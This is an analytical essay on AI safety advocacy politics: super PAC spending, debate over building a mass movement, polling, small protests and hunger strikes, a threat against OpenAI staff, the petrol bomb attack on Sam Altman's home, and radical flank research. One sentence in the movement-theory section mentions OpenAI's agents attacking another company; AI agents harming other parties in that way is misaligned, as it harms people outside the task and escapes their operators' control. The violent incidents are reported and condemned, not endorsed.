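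The totals that journalists published also obscured the difference between the two sides. White opens by claiming that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million trying to "hand-pick the next Congress." That total must include Public First, since crypto groups account for $170 million and the AI groups on both sides for $79 million. Readers could not tell from that figure that much of the AI money had gone to people who wanted stricter regulation.

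Some of this is unfair. Public First's donors include people with no stake in Anthropic, and Carson says employees of OpenAI and Google have contributed. But Anthropic, which was about to go public, had supplied about half the nonprofit's money, and reporters would have been negligent to leave that out.

Other coverage still distinguished between the two sides. Axios described Bores as "pro-AI safety", and Transformer's tracker sorts the committees into "pro-safety" and "pro-innovation", although Transformer gets most of its money from the community's largest funder. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler were more favourable to Bores, writing that Big Tech's money had "buried" him but not mentioning that AI groups had spent more than twice as much to help him.

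The campaign also exposed safety advocates to the kind of accusations they were more used to making. During the primary, Schlossberg claimed that bots and fake accounts were working for Bores, a form of astroturfing, which means presenting support organised from above as spontaneous. According to The Verge, Politico followed up the claim and found a deeper network behind it. The law bars candidates from coordinating their messages with super PACs, and AIChief says Bores's campaign kept to that rule. He therefore could not tell his supporters to stop using methods that might hurt him.

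Guardrails Alliance seems to have understood the problem. It drew attention to its unions and ordinary technology workers, and promised only $250,000 for Bores, a tiny sum compared with Public First's. It wanted much the same result in Manhattan as Anthropic's allies, but it could attack corporate money in politics without having to explain where its own money came from.

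## Mass campaigning, protest and the reputation of moderates

Public First could buy advertisements, but it couldn't show legislators a large number of voters who cared about AI safety unprompted. Some advocates think only a popular movement, like those for civil rights or the climate, can do that. Others fear that a badly run movement would embarrass the experts officials already listen to and make genuine public support for AI regulation look like the work of paid organisers.

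### Why Leicht opposes a movement

The most detailed objection comes from Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that people join a movement because of a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge it by whether it wins that demand. If the leaders change the demand, members may feel betrayed. AI safety advocates have to change their demands often, because the technology keeps changing and nobody knows much yet about which rules would work. Leicht thinks a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold for models trained with about 10²⁵ calculations, would have an unworkable demand by now.

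Road-safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. AI safety campaigners have no comparable measure of extinction risk, so they would struggle to show their members that a new demand served the old purpose. They might even celebrate a setback, such as a company's decision to stop releasing its best models and use them only internally. That may look cautious, but outsiders then know less about what those models can do.

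Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind a single policy. One reader drew the opposite lesson from the example and thought it showed that a populist movement can survive a change of demands, since much the same coalition had regrouped around migration, under the same leader, and blamed elites for thwarting Brexit. The reader conceded that this might strengthen Leicht's conclusion, because goals that keep expanding rarely make good policy.

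PauseAI has mostly avoided the problem by asking for a halt since it began. But a crowd demanding a halt does not tell a legislator how to license auditors or which state laws to keep. Leicht worries that politicians would respond with anything that looked like AI regulation, whether or not it made anyone safer.

He also expects other causes to take the movement over. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general. Those people have clearer demands and could soon set the movement's direction. In 2026 residents organised a large campaign against data centres over electricity bills and noise. They did so without AI safety advocates, which is closer to what Leicht's opponents had predicted than to advocates losing control of a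 movement they had founded.

His third worry is astroturfing. Leicht argues that senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. He thinks the only reason nobody dismissed the whole revolt as an AI safety operation is that PauseAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly because they may be a sign of many more voters who feel the same.

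Organisers could make a flood of calls a weaker sign of voters' anger, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a senator thinks there is an even chance that her voters are angry about AI. Her office will get a flood of calls with probability 0.8 if they are and 0.1 if they aren't, so a flood raises her estimate that they are angry to 0.4/0.45, or 89 per cent. Now suppose a well-funded group could produce the same flood 60 per cent of the time even if voters didn't care. The calls would then raise her estimate only to 0.4/0.7, or 57 per cent, although her voters may be just as angry as before.

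This works only while the senator has little other evidence of what voters think. By November 2026 she could look at exit polls and at votes on data centres in ten states, which organisers could not fake by flooding her phone lines. Leicht's worry was therefore more serious in 2025 than it is now, at least for anger at AI in general. Politicians still have much less independent evidence about whether voters care how companies test dangerous models.

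Leicht wants many narrow groups that can credibly speak for young people, workers or artists, rather than one broad movement. His model is Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Opponents would find it harder to blame such groups for an unruly AI safety march. But a workers' group that turned out to depend on AI safety donors would look more like astroturfing than a march would if its organisers had stated their aims openly.

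### What organisers say in reply

Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the political group Humans First, calls Leicht's outlook a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what is in them. If the AI safety community stays away, he argues, the laws won't address its concerns. McCoy adds that people who have already suffered from a technology will fight it hardest. A campaign based on that view would start with people such as graduates who can't find work or women humiliated with deepfakes.

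McCoy sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as symptoms of a problem that AI safety advocates have also been describing, in which a few unaccountable billionaires gather enormous power. This is a good recruiting message, but it shifts attention away from the fear McLean's specialists named most often, which was of the machines themselves taking control. That could happen even to a company with admirable owners. An organiser who tells the public that billionaires are the problem has already begun the takeover Leicht warns about.

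John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades before he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs the AI Risk Network, which makes videos for a general audience. His main concern is extinction, but he told Transformer that advocates have to take "side roads" through whatever already bothers people. The reporter illustrates this with an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is telling ChatGPT. Sherman would like people with these worries to hear about the larger danger from neighbours rather than from "strangers from a foreign land".

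Sherman also answered Leicht directly, furious at the idea that a small group in San Francisco might decide who gets to discuss his children's future. Leicht replied that he had no objection to people getting involved, only to strategists incubating that involvement. He added that if the public was as ready as Sherman believed, nobody needed to build a movement.

That reply works only if popular movements start by themselves. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, admires the British campaign against slavery, in which a small committee that included lawyers and parliamentarians began organising in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807. Few people would now call the public's disgust at slavery artificial because a committee had encouraged it. Transformer points out that full abolition took about three more decades, which is far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

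Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, supplies much of the theory on the organisers' side. Its 2025 report on AI called most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and thought movements could put the necessary pressure on companies and governments. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article from the group, lists five things that decide whether a movement takes off:

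- a grievance that many people share;
- an event that makes the danger vivid;
- leaders with a story that connects scattered complaints;
- money, networks and press attention;
- a political system that is open to change.

The article found little of this in place. People were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and protests such as the 2023 Hollywood strikes had remained separate from one another. By late 2026 there was plenty of anger, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and voters had just replaced the majority in Congress. But AI safety advocates still had no story that connected complaints about data centre noise to the fear of AI that nobody can control.

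Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the 2025 report, told Transformer that the climate movement can tolerate very different tactics because its members agree on one goal, limiting warming. She wondered whether the various critics of AI could agree on a goal, and suggested that they might if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, doubted it. He expected passionate newcomers with a poor grasp of the problem to overwhelm any alliance, citing disputes over how much water data centres use. Rogers thinks technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

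The organisers' complaint that expert advocacy has achieved too little is fair but somewhat overstated. Experts and negotiators won California's transparency law and a place for evaluators inside two companies. They haven't won any binding limit on what those companies may build, and there is no sign that a few more meetings would produce one. Nobody has shown that a popular movement would do better, because nobody has yet created one around this issue.

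### What the public worries about

In an NBC News poll cited by Transformer in April 2026, American voters viewed AI less favourably on balance than ICE, the very unpopular federal immigration agency. That gives organisers a lot of hostility to draw on, but existential risk ranked last among people's worries in the 2025 Seismic poll, behind lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

People who rank extinction last may still think it could happen. McCoy says that people's present concerns don't mean "they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which suggests he is right.

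Both camps can find support in these figures. Leicht can say that a mass movement would attract people whose main concern is something else. Sherman can reply that only these people are available in large numbers, and that many of them already partly accept the rest of the movement's case.

Transformer reports that, in the Seismic poll, women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs, so the group most receptive to the field's public case is underrepresented among the people making it.

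PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) claims that most people already support pausing advanced AI development, but saying so in a poll takes much less commitment than joining a protest.

None of these polls measured what people think of the advocates. Leicht believes the community's reputation is an asset that a movement could ruin, while his critics think the community is too obscure or too strange for its reputation to be worth protecting. Neither side cites a survey of public opinion about the community.

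### How large the protests have been

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes PauseAI as a global movement with local chapters. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and its protests have often been very small. Elmore has said this is because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

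In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi told Transformer that he had found a short PauseAI protest he attended frustrating, because a company can ignore people who go home the same day. He wanted to come back every day and be "actually annoying". The strikers addressed the companies rather than governments, the usual target of climate hunger strikers, but none of the companies stopped its work.

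Trazzi also organised Stop the AI Race, the march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026. Estimates of the crowd outside Anthropic's office range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred, and Transformer reported that most of them were white men. The marchers wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did too. This demand is reasonable but hard to turn into a slogan. Considerably more people signed the AI company employees' open letter that July than had marched.

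Stop AI, a smaller group, goes further and breaks the law without using violence. Its members blocked the gates of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025, and police have arrested several of them since 2024. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, Wynd Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco, and about 20 members held a press conference on the steps of City Hall before her hearing. In November 2025, a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a theatre.

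These numbers are tiny for a city with San Francisco's history of protest. The marches and fasts attracted journalists, so they may have made more people aware of the issue than the size of the crowds suggests, but they can't have shown any politician that ignoring the issue would lose votes.

### The threat against OpenAI's offices

Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI until, by Elmore's account, she expelled them for wanting to break the law.

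On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. A message on the company's internal chat warned that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Wired obtained the message, and *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025) quotes it. Goldman identifies the person as Kirchner, then 27, and reports that callers had told the police he was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and murder people.

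Kirchner had already fallen out with his group. He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, Stop AI said its members had found his home unlocked and empty that Friday morning. They knew of no specific threat, but they thought he might be a danger to himself or others and had warned security staff at the large AI companies. He was still missing the following April.

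Kirchner helped found Stop AI, so the group can't describe him as a stranger. But when its members feared what he might do, they turned him in and warned AI companies, even though they regarded those companies as a threat to everyone alive. PauseAI US also condemned violence and threats of violence.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 3.30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and set fire to the gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was injured. According to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document that named other AI executives and investors. The document, quoted in court papers, warned of humanity's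 "impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. The state charges carry from 19 years to life in prison, and two federal charges carry maximums of 10 and 20 years, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis and had previously argued in public for peaceful ways to deal with AI. Prosecutors say he spent weeks renting a car, buying a gun and looking for Altman. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but refused to release him before trial because of the danger to the public.

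On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defendant's diagnosis could have qualified him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers weren't asking for this at the time. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

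His known links to the activist groups are slight, though much of the evidence comes from the groups themselves. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, using a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Moderators had warned him about a message they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. After the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but PauseAI stopped this because investigators might want them.

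He also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Members told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were still looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him. The article does not connect her to either group.

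Stop AI's rule against violent talk kept the group from hosting a discussion of violence, as intended. It also meant that the members who might have argued with him never heard from him again.

### Who took the blame

PauseAI immediately condemned the attack and all forms of intimidation, and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the petrol bomb.

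Officials blamed the way people talk about AI. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "incendiary rhetoric" without saying whose. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Altman's reaction was milder. He said that he empathised with people who disliked technology and that everyone should tone down "the rhetoric and tactics". *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) quotes all three.

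Critics of the community had made Krishnan's argument before. Techdirt published *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* after the lockdown of November 2025. After the attack, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, told Goldman that young and anxious people who keep hearing that everyone is about to die may do something desperate, even if nobody tells them to. She didn't accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

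If Weiss-Blatt is right about the rhetoric, the companies share the blame, because a person could learn to fear extinction from Altman's public statements alone. Several people answered Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives also talk about catastrophe. Gazetteer SF reports that Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us" when she explained why she had blocked OpenAI's gates.

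Campaigners argue nearly the opposite. PauseAI says the alternative to peaceful movements is isolated, desperate people acting with nobody to restrain them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made it more important to give people alternatives to violence. Transformer adds that, after decades of frightening messages about the climate, there have been fewer attacks on oil executives than one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

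Both accounts fit the two cases. Kirchner spent years in organised, nonviolent protest before allegedly turning against it, so membership didn't restrain him. Moreno-Gama apparently never took part in any, so lack of contact may have mattered more for him. Illness may also explain much of what he did. Two cases are too few to show much about how rhetoric affects millions of listeners.

Some members of the community thought it should do more than issue condemnations. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the idea that AI safety advocates were to blame. But he said people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to do something extreme, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against treating groups that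 want a pause as if they wanted to destroy machines. He also thought ignoring their concerns would feed resentment.

The reaction on social media was much uglier. Transformer found people on Reddit and Instagram joking about the petrol bomb and offering to pay the suspect's bail, some under their full names. It compared this with the sympathy for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. A reporter's selection of comments can't show how common the feeling was, but the people she quotes seemed to be enjoying an attack on a rich man, and none of them mentioned extinction.

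Anger about AI had also led to threats with no obvious connection to AI safety. Days before the attack on Altman, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Princeton research group that had counted at least six cases in a year of people threatening or harassing local officials over AI or data centres.

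### What experiments show about radical flanks

Leicht's last argument is that moderates will suffer for whatever extremists do. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for any change in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. Rogers told Transformer that radicals can help everyone who works on an issue by making more people care about it, or they can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if they use violence. Her example of radicals helping is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads and were very unpopular. The group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping less radical groups to change policy.

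Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, defined as protest that observers see as harmful or highly disruptive. Participants learned about a movement whose members used either milder tactics or extreme ones, such as vandalism or blocking a highway. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against abortion and against Donald Trump. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of its central cause. Their earlier opinions made little difference to these effects. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral and so felt they had less in common with the protesters.

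Two of the same researchers then studied how protesters affect support for more moderate groups in their movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg describe two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, while the researchers varied the tactics or demands of a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, participants thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands didn't have this effect.

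The third study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024), looked at a real protest. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much older and more conventional environmental group, and to support it more.

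The survey had no comparison group, so something other than the protest may have caused the change. A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time, and anyone who followed the news closely that week would have heard about both. Several of the researchers worked for Social Change Lab, which favours social movements, although that is no reason to doubt the figures.

The results seem to conflict mainly because the researchers measured support for different groups. In the 2020 experiments, people judged the movement that had behaved badly, while in the later studies they judged a well-behaved group alongside it. One roadblock could easily make people dislike the protesters and think better of Friends of the Earth.

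But in the 2020 experiments, extreme tactics usually lost the cause some support too. A moderate organisation might gain members while its policy lost support among voters, which would leave a group trying to pass a law worse off.

### Whether this applies to AI safety

The 2022 experiments give little support to one of Elmore's main arguments for demanding a halt, which is that the demand would make people who ask for compulsory testing look moderate. In the experiments, a second group made the first look more moderate through its tactics but not its demands. PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful protest, so it may be helping the moderates less than she hopes. Stop AI's blockades are more like the tactics that produced the effect.

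Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct, and he doubts that anyone would make that distinction in AI safety. The links between its groups are easy to find. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Stop AI's founders came out of PauseAI, and the names are so alike that Goldman had to explain which was which. Elmore and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, both spoke at the march in San Francisco.

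The effect can occur between groups that share a cause, since Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth both want to stop global warming. A bigger difference from AI safety may be that the British public has known Friends of the Earth for decades. People who already have an opinion of a moderate group can compare it with protesters who block roads. Most people have never heard of an AI safety organisation, so a protest or a petrol bomb attack may be the first thing they learn about any of them. Leicht makes a similar point about how badly Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud hurt the community's reputation.

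Participants in the 2022 experiments also read neutral descriptions, and nobody told them that the moderates had inspired the radicals. Well-placed opponents of AI safety do make that claim. Krishnan's word "doomers" covers a man with a petrol bomb, a PauseAI volunteer and a researcher who tests models for Anthropic, and his audience knew little about any of them.

Leicht's prediction about opponents was therefore correct, but the opponents may not have persuaded anyone. Within two months of the attack, President Trump had signed an order on testing advanced models, and the bipartisan draft with federal audits had appeared. If the attack had badly discredited moderate advocates, politicians might have avoided the subject for longer. But these politicians were reacting mostly to what the newest models could do, so they may have cared little about the advocates' reputation.

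A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could survey the same people about a moderate AI safety group before and after a protest announced in advance, as Ostarek and colleagues did for Friends of the Earth, and compare them with people who hadn't heard about the protest. They would probably have to describe the group first, since many respondents may not know of it.

Moderate organisations have acted without waiting for the results. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' offices and "burn them down". Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down. The center said that the connotations of such statements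 didn't reflect its values. Leicht thinks moderates need this kind of separation, but the center made it only after Sherman had begun to run its public engagement.
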